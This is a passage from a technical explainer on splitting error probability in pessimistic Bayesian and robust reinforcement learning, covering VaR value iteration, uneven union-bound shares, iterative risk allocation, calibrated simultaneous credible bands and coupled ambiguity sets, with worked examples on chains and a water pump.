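| Method | RiverSwim | Inventory | Pest population, few draws | Pest population, more draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaR | 68.5 | 458.0 | −3,102 | −4,577 |
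| VaR with the normal formula | 67.3 | 452.8 | −4,006 | −4,570 |
| Credible ball (L1) | 67.3 | 369.7 | −5,615 | −6,013 |
| Weighted credible ball (L1) | 67.9 | 454.1 | −5,290 | −5,408 |
| Soft-robust | 61.8 | 460.6 | −3,647 | −6,933 |

A looser bound doesn't always lead to a worse policy. The VaR methods clearly beat the credible balls on the pest problems, but in RiverSwim the differences are smaller than the reported uncertainty of about 5 in the VaR score. Several methods have exactly the same score in RiverSwim, so they probably chose equivalent policies.

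The soft-robust method, which Lobo and colleagues describe as maximising the mean return over the posterior, provides no lower bound. It still scores best on inventory at δ = 5%, on RiverSwim and inventory at δ = 15%, and on all four problems at δ = 30%. Its RiverSwim score at δ = 30% is 165, compared with 124 for the better of the two VaR methods. These results fit Lobo and colleagues' suggestion that the method does well when the task requires less robustness.

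It is unclear from the main text and appendices whether the VaR runs used α = δ/S, as the guarantee requires, or α = δ. With α = δ/S and only 80 draws, the estimated quantile for inventory and the smaller pest problem would be the lowest draw at all three values of δ. The method would then produce the same policies from the same draws whether δ was 5% or 30%, which could explain why it falls behind as δ increases. With α = δ, the method would respond to δ but lack the all-states guarantee. If the credible balls used δ/(SA) in that case, part of their disadvantage would come from the stricter level rather than from having to cover every value function.

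### When the goal may change

A set that works for every value function remains valid when the rewards change. Suppose the rewards in the three-outcome example change to −1 for the second outcome and 0.25 for the third. The half-space built for the old rewards only limits the probability of the third outcome, so in the worst case the second outcome is certain and the guaranteed return is −1. The L1 ball of radius 0.277 still guarantees about −0.52. Someone who has the posterior can compute a new quantile for the new rewards and get a better guarantee, about −0.46. The ball is therefore useful mainly to people who receive the ambiguity set but not the posterior, or who want one guarantee that holds for all future goals together.

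In the Bayesian interpretation the data are fixed, so a new quantile is valid if the new goal depends only on the data. It can fail if the goal carries other information about the true model, for example if a competitor with a better model chooses the goal. In the frequentist interpretation, even a goal chosen from the agent's own data can make the quantile invalid.

Kandemir and Çelikok (2026), in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, prove such a result for agents that explore. One of these, Bayes-UCBVI, is optimistic because it values each action at an upper quantile of the posterior for the current value function. For a fixed reward function, its regret (the reward it loses compared with the best policy) grows roughly as the square root of the number of episodes K. If an adversary uses the agent's data to choose a new reward function before each episode, the regret on some problems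 is at least of order K/ln K, so the agent hardly improves with experience. The regret is larger because each quantile is accurate only for a reward function chosen without using the data.

Kandemir and Çelikok compare this with an agent whose exploration bonus depends on how much it expects to learn about the transitions, whatever the reward. The bonus is about as wide as an L1 confidence set, and the agent stays optimistic for every goal at once. This increases regret by a factor of about √S on their hardest problems, where no agent that ignores past goals can avoid the increase. The same factor appears in the radius ratio at a fixed α. The extra regret disappears if the adversary has to fix all the goals before the first episode.

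The theorem concerns upper bounds and active exploration, so its regret rates don't carry over to a pessimistic agent with a fixed log. Its two agents also use different priors, which makes them harder to compare. But lower quantiles have the same statistical problem, since a bound that is valid for each goal separately may not be valid for a goal that someone picks because the data are misleading about it.

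If the possible goals can be listed in advance, a union bound that splits the error probability δ over the goals as well as the states can give a smaller penalty than covering every value function. With 100 states and 100 goals, each quantile has level δ/10,000, and the one-step penalty under a normal posterior rises from 3.3 to 4.4 standard deviations. An ellipsoidal credible region that covers every conceivable goal has a penalty of 12.3 standard deviations. The list would need about 10³¹ goals before the union bound's penalty became that large.

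## Can the error probability be split unevenly or over fewer states?

A union bound can split the error probability unevenly across states. The δ/S proof uses only the sum of the shares, so it also works if each state s gets its own share δ_s, provided the shares sum to at most δ. The operator remains a monotone contraction when it takes a different quantile in each state.

### The best split for a chain

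Take a chain like the ten-state one, but let the amount of data vary, so that the advance probability in state s has posterior Beta(n_s, 1). Its δ_s-quantile is δ_s^(1/n_s), and the bound at the start is the product of these quantiles. The logarithm of the start bound is

Σ ln(δ_s) / n_s.

Moving a tiny amount ε of error probability from state j to state i changes this sum by ε/(n_i δ_i) − ε/(n_j δ_j). No such move helps at the best split, so n_s δ_s is the same in every state and the best shares δ_s are proportional to 1/n_s.

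Suppose two states have n = 1,000 and n = 10, and δ is 5%. Equal shares of 2.5% give quantiles of 0.996 and 0.691, and a start bound of 0.689. The best split gives 0.05% to the well-observed state and 4.95% to the other. The quantiles become 0.992 and 0.740, and the start bound rises to 0.735. The exact 5% quantile of the start value is 0.740, so the uneven split removes about nine-tenths of the unnecessary pessimism at the start.

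In the original ten-state chain, every state has the same posterior, so splitting the error probability equally is already best and the start bound stays at 0.589.

### Visits and uncertainty

The best split generally gives a larger share to a state if the policy visits it often and its one-step return is very uncertain. Let d(s) be the expected discounted number of visits to state s from the start, and η_s the posterior density of its one-step return at the quantile. A small extra share ε raises that quantile by about ε/η_s, which raises the bound at the start state by about d(s)ε/η_s. At the best split, d(s)/η_s is the same in every state that gets a share. For normal posteriors, this makes the shares roughly proportional to d(s)σ_s, where σ_s is the standard deviation of the one-step return.

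Thin tails keep the union bound's penalty small, but they also limit how much a better split can reduce it. Suppose the posteriors are normal, δ = 5%, and 10 of 100 states have a weight d(s)σ_s ten times that of the others. The best split gives 0.29% to each of the ten and 0.024% to each of the rest, instead of 0.05% to every state. This reduces the total penalty at the start by only about 5.5%. The reduction is largest when a single state has nearly all the weight, which halves the penalty from 3.29 to 1.64 standard deviations.

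A split that is best for the start can be worse elsewhere, as the water pump shows:

| Share for good pump | Share for worn pump | Bound for good pump | Bound for worn pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.76 | 1.34 |
| 4.5% | 0.5% | 3.86 | 1.20 |
| 5% | 0% | 3.77 | 1.00 |

A pump that starts out good is expected to spend 5 discounted days good and only 1.25 worn, so the good state should get most of the error probability. The second row is close to the best split if all pumps start out good, but an operator who buys worn pumps would prefer the first row. In the last row, the operator assumes that a worn pump always fails after one day. This assumption can't be too optimistic, so the worn state needs no share of the error probability, and the bound for a good pump is still slightly higher than with equal shares. In the two-state chain, by contrast, giving either state a share of zero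 would reduce the start bound to zero.

Finding the best split is circular because the visits depend on the policy, the policy depends on the pessimistic value function, and the value function depends on the split. The densities η_s also depend on the value function.

### Risk allocation in control

A similar problem arises in chance-constrained control, where a planner looks for the best sequence of control inputs that keeps the probability of breaking any constraint below a limit Δ. For example, a racing car must avoid the walls throughout the race. The planner keeps a safety margin from each wall at each time step, and the size of the margin depends on the share of Δ assigned to that wall and time step.

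Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014), in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*, trace the use of the union bound here, under the name Boole's inequality, to two papers from 2006. They criticise the equal shares in those papers as too conservative. Ono and Williams (2008), in *Iterative Risk Allocation*, had already treated the shares as a resource to distribute. Their algorithm alternates between the plan and the shares:

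1. Give every constraint an equal share of Δ.
2. Find the cheapest plan that respects the resulting margins.
3. Identify the constraints whose margins the plan doesn't touch. Their actual failure probabilities are below their shares, so move each share part of the way down to the actual probability.
4. Divide the freed probability equally among the constraints whose margins do restrict the plan.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the cost stops improving, or until the plan touches all of the margins or none of them.

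The cost never rises from one round to the next, because step 3 leaves the current plan feasible and step 4 only loosens margins. For linear systems with Gaussian disturbances, a convex cost and Δ of at most 50%, Ono and Williams prove that choosing the shares is a convex problem. Their algorithm is still not guaranteed to find the optimum, because it stops when the plan touches every margin, even if a different split would have a lower cost.

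They tested it on 237 random problems with Δ = 5%. The plans had an average cost of 0.091 and an average failure probability of 3.8%. An older method, which draws an ellipsoid around the likely trajectories, produced plans with an average cost of 0.350 that failed less than 0.001% of the time. This comparison did not include equal shares, but *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (2020) did in a trajectory-planning example. With equal shares, the true risk was far below the allocated risk, while iterative allocation brought the two close together. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) still uses the method, splitting a joint limit with Boole's inequality and choosing the shares online.

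An agent can use the same kind of loop for a pessimistic value function. It starts with equal shares, computes the policy, estimates d(s)/η_s in each state, moves error probability to the states where this ratio is highest, and recomputes. Each round gives a valid bound, so the agent can stop after any round and keep the best one. But step 3 of the control algorithm has no direct counterpart when the posterior is continuous. A smaller share then always lowers the quantile, so no state has unused error probability to move.

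When the posterior is a set of sampled models, splitting the error probability evenly can leave some of it unused because of rounding. With 1,000 models, 30 states and δ = 5%, each state may ignore its worst 1.67 models, which rounds down to one. The 30 states together use 30 of the 50 models that δ allows, and the agent can assign the other 20 to the states where they help most. If it tries many splits on the same models, it will favour splits that benefit from sampling noise, so it should compute the final bound from fresh draws.

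### States that need no share

A state needs no share of the error probability if its transition probabilities are known, because the one-step inequality there holds with certainty. This is why the failed pump has never had a share. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) applies the same rule to individual transitions, dividing the permitted error only among the unknown ones. A state also needs no share if all its possible next states lead to the same one-step return, since the probabilities then don't matter.

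States the policy can't reach need no share if the guarantee excludes them. Let R be the set of states the returned policy can reach from the start. The policy never leaves R, so the domination lemma applies to R alone and the shares can be δ/|R|. If the policy can reach only 1,000 of a million states, the penalty per step falls from 5.33 to 3.89 standard deviations under a normal posterior. The agent can avoid circularity by first computing a policy with equal shares over all states, then evaluating that policy again with the larger shares.

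This requires certainty about which transitions are impossible. A Dirichlet prior with a positive count for every state makes every state reachable, no matter how much data the log contains. An engineer who knows that a pump cannot go from failed to good without a repair can build that into the prior. Without such knowledge, the agent can still give rarely visited states no share of the error probability and assign them the lowest value that the rewards allow. The guarantee then covers all states, and the bound at the start state is only slightly looser if the policy seldom visits those states even under the pessimistic transition probabilities.

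### Savings in statistical model checking

Statistical model checking uses sampled runs to estimate how likely an unknown system is to reach a goal. The usual method divides δ equally among all transitions and computes an interval for each. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *What Are the Odds?*, list the transitions for which this is wasteful:

- If an action has only two possible next states, one interval is enough, because the two probabilities add up to 1.
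- If the structure of the model already shows that a state reaches the goal with probability 0 or 1, its transitions need no interval.
- Within a group of states where the agent can always get from any state to any other, all states have the same chance of reaching the goal, so only the exits matter. This doesn't carry over to discounted rewards, where delay is costly.
- If a state has only one predecessor, the method can estimate the probability of both steps together instead of each separately.

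If the agent treats the whole ten-state chain as one step, it needs only one quantile, the 5% quantile of the product, and the bound at the start state rises from 0.589 to 0.855. However, the bound no longer covers the states inside the chain.

Meggendorfer and colleagues measure how much each improvement reduces the number of samples needed. Combining two-step chains reduces it by a factor of 1.23 on average, and using one interval for two next states by 1.05. Replacing the union bound with the product rule for independent distributions reduces it by a factor of 1.01. All the improvements that use only the model's structure, together with a better interval formula, reduce it by a factor of 1.75. Tailoring the analysis to a specific goal reduces it by a factor of 91 on average and 1,579 at most. In tests on nine complete problems, the overall reduction ranged from 2-fold to 134-fold.

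The largest reductions in sample count must come mostly from transitions that no longer need samples and from better intervals, because giving each remaining transition a larger share of the error probability has a small effect. With Hoeffding's inequality and δ = 10%, going from 1,000 unknown transitions to 10 reduces the number of samples per transition by a factor of only 1.9. An agent with a fixed log has already collected its samples, so removing states should help it much less.

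Meggendorfer and colleagues leave unequal shares of the error probability for important states to future work, and suggest finding them by gradient descent. Their newer paper, *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026), also relies on equal shares for state–action pairs, but improves how the method uses each share over time.

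### Infinitely many states

A queue with no maximum length has infinitely many states, and δ/S would give each of them nothing. Unequal shares solve this problem. If the states have numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, state s can get

δ_s = 6δ / (π²s²).

These shares add up to δ because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6. The union bound also holds for countably many events, and the domination lemma still holds if the rewards are bounded and γ is below 1. The largest excess m in the lemma's proof may then be a limit that no state reaches, but the inequality m ≤ γm still follows.

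With δ = 5%, the first state gets 3.04%, the tenth 0.03% and the thousandth 0.000003%. Under a normal posterior, the penalties are 1.9, 3.4 and 5.4 standard deviations. An equal split over 1,000 states would give each a penalty of 3.9. The thousandth state's penalty is larger under the uneven split because some of the error probability is reserved for the infinitely many states after it. The numbering should therefore start with the states that matter most, such as short queues.

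Shares that shrink too fast lead to large penalties in later states. If each state gets half the share of the one before, starting with δ/2, the penalty in the thousandth state is 37 standard deviations. Kueffner and colleagues prove a similar result for repeated analyses of growing data, where exponentially shrinking shares eventually give intervals at least as wide as polynomially shrinking shares do. If the analyses are evenly spaced, the worst-case width under exponential shares never converges to zero. No choice of shares works for a continuous state space, since uncountably many positive shares can't have a finite sum.

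*State-free Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Pacchiano and Zhang, 2024) splits the error probability δ into shrinking shares for an agent that doesn't know how many states exist. The i-th state the agent discovers gets δ/(2i²), which the algorithm divides among actions and episodes. States the agent never reaches use none of δ, and the algorithm's regret bound depends on the number of reachable states instead of the total number.

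### Choosing the split after seeing the data

The best shares depend on the data, through the counts n_s and the policy. The Bayesian guarantee still holds because it is conditional on the data, which fix the split, and it holds for every fixed split. The agent can therefore try many splits and report the one with the highest lower bound at the start state, provided that it computes the posterior quantiles accurately.

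A frequentist can't do this. Suppose the 20 noisy readings in the earlier example come from states instead of actions. After seeing them, the analyst gives the full 5% to the state with the highest reading and none to the others, whose bounds are so low that they can't fail. The bound for that state is too high 64% of the time, as it was for the agent that picked the best-looking action.

A frequentist analyst can fix the split in advance, for instance from the planned number of observations in each state. Choosing it from the data widens the intervals. The analyst can choose the split with one half of the data and compute the bounds from the other half, which makes the intervals about √2 times as wide. With a list of K candidate splits, the analyst can instead give each a total error probability of δ/K, so that all K sets of bounds hold simultaneously. Chen and colleagues base a state's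 share on when the agent first reaches it, so they leave out only the first observation from that state, which widens the intervals very little.

Deciding when to stop collecting data raises the same issue. Kueffner and colleagues found that most earlier model-checking methods use the full δ in every round of sampling and stop when the interval is narrow enough. They prove that standard intervals recomputed this way after every observation can be certain to exclude the true probability at some point. One remedy is to allow the i-th analysis an error probability of only 6δ/(π²i²). A Bayesian who stops when the bound looks good needs no such correction for the final bound, which holds with posterior probability 1 − δ given the data so far. But claiming that all the bounds reported along the way are correct would require dividing δ among the reports.

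## Can draws from the joint posterior replace the union bound?

The union bound uses only the failure probability of each state. Draws of whole models from the posterior also show which failures occur together, so an agent can use them to estimate the joint probability instead of bounding it. This works well and takes little computation for one fixed policy, but it doesn't help the agent find the policy.

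### A calibrated band for one policy

The first version looks for a single quantile level ζ that all states can share:

1. Draw M complete models from the posterior.
2. Solve each model for the policy's value function, which gives M values for every state.
3. For a trial level ζ, use the ζ-quantile of each state's M values as its lower bound.
4. Count the share of draws whose values are at or above the bounds in every state.
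5. Use bisection to find the highest ζ for which this share is at least 1 − δ.

Bisection works because raising ζ raises every bound, so the share in step 4 can only fall. The search can start with the range from δ/S to δ. The union bound guarantees the required share at δ/S, and δ is the level for a single state.

Statisticians call the result a simultaneous credible band. Montiel Olea and Plagborg-Møller (2017), in *Simultaneous Confidence Bands*, give the algorithm for two-sided bands and apply it to estimates of how an economy responds to a shock month by month. Apart from simulation error, the joint posterior probability that all the values lie within the band is exactly 1 − δ. *Quasi-Bayesian Local Projections* (2025) uses their approach for the same kind of response curve.

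The second version works with standard deviations:

1. From the same draws, compute the mean m(s) and standard deviation σ(s) of each state's value.
2. For each draw, find the largest standardised shortfall in any state, which is the maximum over s of (m(s) − V(s))/σ(s).
3. Let c be the 1 − δ quantile of these M maxima.
4. Set the lower bound in each state to m(s) − cσ(s).

This version needs far fewer draws when there are many states. With 1,000 draws and δ = 5%, 50 of the maxima lie above c, however many states there are. The first version may need quantiles close to level δ/S, which are hard to estimate by sampling because they are so extreme.

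The table shows both versions for the water pump under "always run", calculated exactly instead of from draws. It also includes the VaR operator for comparison.

| Method | Worn pump | Good pump | Both bounds hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaR operator, α = 2.5% | 1.34 | 3.76 | 97% |
| 2.5% quantile of each whole value | 1.34 | 4.39 | 95.3% |
| Calibrated quantile, ζ = 2.67% | 1.35 | 4.41 | 95% |
| Standardised shortfall | 0.7 | 4.7 | 95% |

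The second row still splits δ with the union bound, but it takes quantiles of whole values instead of one-step returns. That change accounts for nearly all of the improvement, and calibration adds only 0.02 for a good pump. The same happens in the ten-state chain, where the operator's start bound is 0.589, the 0.5% quantile of the whole value is 0.82, and the calibrated band, with ζ at about 1.4%, gives 0.83. The union bound loosens the result much less with whole-value quantiles because they apply the stricter level once instead of at every step.

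The last row shows the weakness of the standardised version. A worn pump's value has a long upper tail, which makes its standard deviation large, so the method sets a lower bound of 0.7, even though a worn pump always earns at least 1 on its first day. That bound can never fail, so the band is valid but uses the entire error probability on the good pump. Quantiles avoid this problem because they adapt to the shape of each distribution.

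### Comparison with Bonferroni and Šidák

If the values are jointly normal, each of these methods places every state's bound the same number of standard deviations below that state's mean. For 100 states and δ = 5%, that number is 3.29 with the union bound (Bonferroni) and 3.28 with Šidák's correction, whatever the correlations. The calibrated number is about 3.05 if every pair of values has correlation 0.5, 2.4 if the correlation is 0.9, and 1.64 if the values are perfectly correlated.

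Montiel Olea and Plagborg-Møller prove the corresponding ranking for two-sided bands in large samples. The calibrated band, which they call sup-t, is never wider than Šidák's, which is never wider than Bonferroni's. In their main example, a curve over 37 monthly horizons, the calibrated band is about 35% narrower than Bonferroni's at a 68% confidence level. In their simulations, the calibrated bands were 20–25% narrower at 68% and 10–20% narrower at 90%, so the reduction at 95% is probably smaller still.

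If the estimates are nearly independent, calibrating the cut-off by simulation improves very little on Bonferroni. *Calibrated Horizon-Weighted Local Projection Designs for Markov Switchbacks* (2026) reports that separate 95% intervals for a curve up to horizon 8 cover the whole curve only 63–68% of the time, and that simulated cut-offs of 2.74 to 2.77 standard errors restore 95% coverage. These figures are consistent with a curve of nine points, counting horizon 0, for which the Bonferroni cut-off is 2.77. *Simultaneous Inference Bands for Autocorrelations* (2025) points out that Bonferroni has the advantage of needing only the variance of each estimate, not the correlations.

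Value functions are a favourable case because different states often lead to the same later states. In the chain, the state with ten advances to go and the next one share nine uncertain advances. The logarithms of their values have a correlation of 0.95, even though the posteriors for the ten states are independent.

A band with a common level is also a reasonable default when nobody knows which states will matter. Montiel Olea and Plagborg-Møller compare bands by the ratio of their width to that of the best band for a particular reader, who might care about one point or about the average width. For normal estimates, their common-level band has the smallest worst-case ratio. A reader who cares mainly about the start state can still use an uneven split by choosing a different quantile level for each state and scaling all the levels together.

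Calibration also permits a weaker guarantee, for example that the bounds hold in all but at most ten of 1,000 states. To allow up to m errors, Montiel Olea and Plagborg-Møller replace the largest shortfall in each draw with the (m + 1)-th largest. The band can use this rule, unlike the VaR operator, because each draw already includes the effect of one state's error on the others.

### Why the check needs fresh draws

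The share of draws that satisfy the bounds in every state can overstate how often a new draw would, if the same draws were used to set the bounds. Suppose that 1,000 states have independent values and the agent uses the lowest of 1,000 draws as the bound in each. All 1,000 draws then satisfy every bound. But a new draw falls below the bound in any given state with probability 1/1,001, so it satisfies all 1,000 bounds only 37% of the time.

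The remedy is to compute the bounds from one set of draws and test them on another. If the true failure probability is p, the chance of seeing no failures in M fresh draws is (1 − p)^M. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/M) ≈ 3/M,

because ln 20 is almost exactly 3. With no failures in 1,000 fresh draws, the failure probability is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. The two percentages in such a statement mean different things. The 0.3% is a posterior probability that the bounds are wrong, and the 95% concerns the luck of the simulation.

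Fifty-nine draws without a failure are enough to show that the failure probability is at most 5%, but a band with a true failure probability of 2% would pass this test only 30% of the time. With 1,000 fresh draws, up to 38 failures support the same conclusion, and a band with a true failure probability of 3% passes about 94% of the time. Calibrating the band to, say, 97% helps by leaving some margin.

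These counts assume independent draws, so the agent should space out correlated MCMC draws or count them as fewer independent ones. More draws can't correct a wrong posterior, because the test draws come from the same posterior as the bounds.

### Calibrating the VaR operator

The same test can set the level α in the VaR operator, which also chooses a policy:

1. Run VaR value iteration at a trial level α to get a policy π̂ and a value function v̂.
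2. Draw fresh models and solve each one for the value of π̂.
3. Count the draws in which v̂ exceeds the true value in at least one state.
4. Raise α if there are fewer failures than δ allows, and lower it if there are more.

For the water pump, this procedure would give α = 4.4% instead of 2.5%, raising the bounds to 1.42 for a worn pump and 4.01 for a good one. In the chain, α could rise from 0.5% to about 4.3%. The calibration uses both overlap between failures and compensation by later states, without separating them.

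For a fixed policy, raising α raises v̂ in every state, so failures cannot become less common. When a change in α also changes the policy, the failure rate can jump up or down. Bisection may then miss the best α, but a final test of the chosen α on unused draws is still valid.

Testing many levels on the same fresh draws brings back the selection problem. With K levels and no failures, a union bound over the levels raises the limit from ln(20)/M to ln(20K)/M, or from 3/M to 5.3/M for ten levels. The agent can avoid this by testing the levels in a fixed order, starting with the most cautious, and stopping at the first one that doesn't pass. It then accepts a level that is too high only if it wrongly passes the first such level, which happens at most 5% of the time.

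The separate test draws that Lobo and colleagues use to score their policies could also measure how often v̂ is too high somewhere.

Instead of reporting v̂, the agent can use the operator only to find a policy, then compute a calibrated band for that policy from new draws. In the pump example, this raises the bound for a good pump from 4.01 to 4.41 but lowers the bound for a worn pump from 1.42 to 1.35. Here α is only a setting in the policy search and doesn't have to provide a guarantee.

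Suppose the agent at the start of the ten-state chain can take a guaranteed reward of 0.80 instead of entering the chain. With the calibrated α, the operator values the chain at 0.73, so the agent takes the reward. The agent would prefer the chain only with α above 10.7%, but v̂ is then too high in some state about 15% of the time. The calibrated band for the chain policy gives a lower bound of 0.83 at the start, along with valid bounds in every other state. An agent that tries several levels of α and then computes a band for each resulting policy would therefore find that the chain is the better option.

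### Jointly calibrated ambiguity sets

Joint calibration also works for sets of transition probabilities. The theorem of Behzadian and colleagues requires only that the whole ambiguity set contain the true model with probability 1 − δ, so the set need not be rectangular or built with a union bound. Their algorithm still uses a union bound, giving each state–action pair an error probability of δ/(SA). They call this a notable limitation because it becomes impractical in large problems.

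The agent can avoid the split by adapting the standardised version of the band. For each posterior draw, it measures how far every state–action pair's distribution is from its posterior mean and divides this by the average distance for that pair. It then takes the largest ratio in each draw and finds the 1 − δ quantile c of these maxima. Each pair gets a ball whose radius is c times its average distance. A fraction 1 − δ of the draws fall inside all the balls at once, and the set is still rectangular, so ordinary robust value iteration works.

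If the pairs have independent Dirichlet posteriors, the total error probability is almost the same as with δ/(SA), so the balls shrink very little. The main benefit is in sampling, because the agent estimates c, an ordinary 95% quantile, instead of an extreme quantile for each pair. With a hierarchical posterior, the balls can also be noticeably smaller.

The resulting guarantee covers all states and all policies. It remains pessimistic because each ball protects against every value function and because the worst case can combine the worst distribution from every ball at once.

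### Sets that couple the states

A non-rectangular set can exclude models that are bad everywhere. In the chain, each advance probability q has a loss of −100 ln q, and the ten losses add up to less than 15.7 with posterior probability 95%. The set of all models that meet this limit therefore contains the true model with the same probability. The worst start value in the set is exp(−0.157) = 0.855, which is the exact 5% quantile of the start value's posterior.

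The set also gives valid bounds for the other nine states, but all nine are 0.855 because each state's worst case puts the entire loss into the remaining advances. For the last state, the operator's bound of 0.948 is better. No single model is the worst for every starting state, so no robust Bellman equation connects these bounds.

This set works so well for the start value because its shape matches that value. A more general set loses much of the benefit. Suppose that 100 states have independent normal errors that affect the start value equally, and let one unit be the effect of one standard deviation in one state. The exact 5% quantile of the start value is 16 units below the mean. The union bound, which allows the δ/S quantile in every state, gives a penalty of 329 units, while an ellipsoid that couples the states and contains 95% of the posterior gives 112. Coupling removes about two-thirds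 of the union bound's penalty, but the result is still almost seven times the exact penalty.

*Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument using volumes. As the number of states grows, a ball fills an exponentially shrinking fraction of the smallest rectangular set that contains it. Most of the extra volume lies near the corners, where many states are unusually bad at the same time. But comparing volumes exaggerates the benefit of using the ball, because the loss in value depends on how far a set extends in one direction.

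### What coupling does to the computation

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* describes the problems that arise when one unknown quantity affects several states. In the river example, the worst current depends on whether the agent starts by swimming upstream or drifting downstream. A policy that is best for one starting state may therefore not be best for a random mix of them, and sometimes no policy is best for every mix. The best policy may also need memory, because the agent can learn from early transitions which model is true. Even computing the worst-case return of a given policy can be NP-hard.

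Some coupled sets are easy to handle but may not reduce pessimism. In an r-rectangular set, every next-state distribution is a known mixture of r unknown distributions, so states can share unknowns. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* shows that if rewards depend only on the current state and action, each stationary policy has the same worst-case return in this set as in the larger set that treats all state–action pairs separately. If rewards also depend on the next state, evaluating a policy can be NP-hard even with r = 1.

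Another model of uncertainty limits how often the transition probabilities can deviate from their normal values during a run. It becomes tractable if the agent can observe the number of deviations so far, because the state can then include that count. But it lets the probabilities change over time, whereas the error under a posterior over one fixed model is the same on every visit.

Kumar and colleagues study a single ball around all the transition probabilities. They write it as a union of rectangular sets, one for each way of splitting the radius among the state–action pairs, and evaluate the policy under the worst split. The usual NP-hardness proof requires sets with many separate constraints, so it doesn't apply to this ball. An efficient algorithm could therefore exist, though this doesn't prove that one does. Their method evaluates policies much faster than brute-force search, but it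 assumes the radius is small enough that no probability in the ball becomes negative. This assumption is hard to satisfy when data are scarce and some transitions have probabilities near zero.

Being able to evaluate policies efficiently would still not be enough to find the best one. *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives a problem where the worst case for any policy can be computed in polynomial time, but finding the best policy is NP-hard, with or without randomisation. Gradient methods can get stuck in local optima on this problem. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) proves that when the costs are coupled, finding a policy within a fixed distance of the optimum is NP-hard, even when the set of transition probabilities is finite and rectangular. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) surveys gradient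 algorithms for coupled sets, including some that find the true worst case for a policy but require a lot of computation.

### Scenario guarantees

Research on verification uses sampled models in a similar way. In an uncertain parametric Markov decision process, the transition probabilities are functions of parameters, such as wind strength, that follow a probability distribution. One parameter can affect many states, and sampling the parameters captures the resulting dependence between states without special treatment. The analyst must be able to draw parameter values but doesn't need a formula for their distribution.

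*Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain Parametric MDPs* (2021) applies the scenario approach, a method from optimisation that replaces infinitely many possible constraints with a random sample. As *Scenario Approach for Parametric Markov Models* (2023) summarises it, the method samples parameter values and checks each resulting model separately for a property, such as the agent being able to reach its goal with probability at least 90%. It then bounds the probability that a new model has the property. If all M sampled models have the property and nobody used them to choose it, the 3/M rule gives this bound.

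Scenario theory also covers bounds that come from the sample itself, with no fresh draws. For a fixed policy, take the lowest sampled value in each state as its lower bound. This solves a simple optimisation problem with S unknowns, one per state. The classical theorem for convex problems says that the probability of drawing a sample whose bounds fail with probability above ε is at most

Σ C(M, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(M−i), with i running from 0 to S − 1,

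where C(M, i) is the number of ways to choose i draws from M. For ε = 5% and 95% confidence, this requires 59 draws for one state, 311 for ten, about 2,300 for 100 and about 21,000 for 1,000. The number grows almost in proportion to S, much as it does with the union bound. The theorem has to allow for independent states, where a different draw can set the bound in each one. If the values are strongly correlated, a few draws may set all the bounds, and newer versions of the theory take advantage of this. A test on fresh draws does too, and its size doesn't depend on the number of states.

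*Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (Rickard, Abate and Margellos, 2023) extends scenario guarantees to policies computed from the sampled models. The properties it covers are formulas in a logic for statements about probabilities over time. A formula that concerns only runs from the initial state gives a guarantee only for that state. A guarantee for all states needs the property to hold in every state of the same model.

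### Guarantees, costs and the percentile criterion

| Method | Coverage of the guarantee | Main computation |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated band | All states, one policy | Solve M models for one policy |
| VaR operator with calibrated α | All states, the returned policy | Repeat VaR value iteration, then test each result |
| Jointly calibrated rectangular set | All states, every policy | Measure distances for all pairs, then plan once |
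| Coupled set | All states, every policy | Find the worst model separately for each start; NP-hard in general |
| Scenario verification | The checked property, often only from the start | Check M models |

The band takes about S²M operations per sweep through the states, compared with S²AM for VaR value iteration. It also needs far less memory, because the agent can draw a model, solve it, keep its S values and discard the rest. For 1,000 states and 20,000 draws, the values take 160 megabytes. VaR value iteration needs all the sampled models in every sweep, and storing them took 800 gigabytes in the earlier example with five actions.

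None of these methods solves the percentile criterion exactly. A calibrated band can measure one policy's return quantile as accurately as the number of draws allows, but there are A^S deterministic policies to compare. Ambiguity sets make planning easier by replacing the quantile with a worst case, which is usually lower. Changing α in the VaR operator produces a short list of candidate policies, which may not include the best one.

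Suppose an agent can choose between two routes, each with ten states and a Beta(100, 1) posterior for every advance probability. On the first route the probabilities are independent, while on the second they are all the same unknown number. The 5% quantile of the return is 0.855 on the first route and 0.741 on the second. The VaR operator uses one state's posterior at a time, so it gives both routes the same value at every α. Draws of whole models would reveal the difference, but only if the agent already has both policies to compare.

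## What can be done when there are too many states to count?

A pump's vibration sensor can read any number in a range, so if the state includes that reading, each state's equal share of δ, δ/S, is zero. Each state then needs a lower bound with no chance of failing, and the only such bound may be the lowest value the rewards allow. Unequal positive shares can add up to δ over an infinite list of states, but not over a continuum.

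Rounding the readings makes S finite again, but ten sensors with 100 levels each already give 10²⁰ states. Even so, under a normal posterior with δ = 5%, the union bound requires a penalty of only 9.6 standard deviations per step. The bigger problem is that almost none of these states appear in the log, so nearly all the standard deviations stay as large as they were under the prior. The agent has to learn about each state from data on other states, which requires an assumption about how states are related. The guarantee can then depend on how rich a class of functions the assumption allows, instead of on the number of states.

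### One ellipsoid for all states

In a linear model, d known features describe each state–action pair. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, assume that the expected reward and the probability of each next state are both linear in these features, in a task that lasts H steps. For any value function v, the one-step return is then

φ(s, a)ᵀw = φ₁(s, a)w₁ + … + φ_d(s, a)w_d,

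where φ(s, a) holds the features and w holds d unknown numbers. The vector w depends on v and on the time step, but not on the state.

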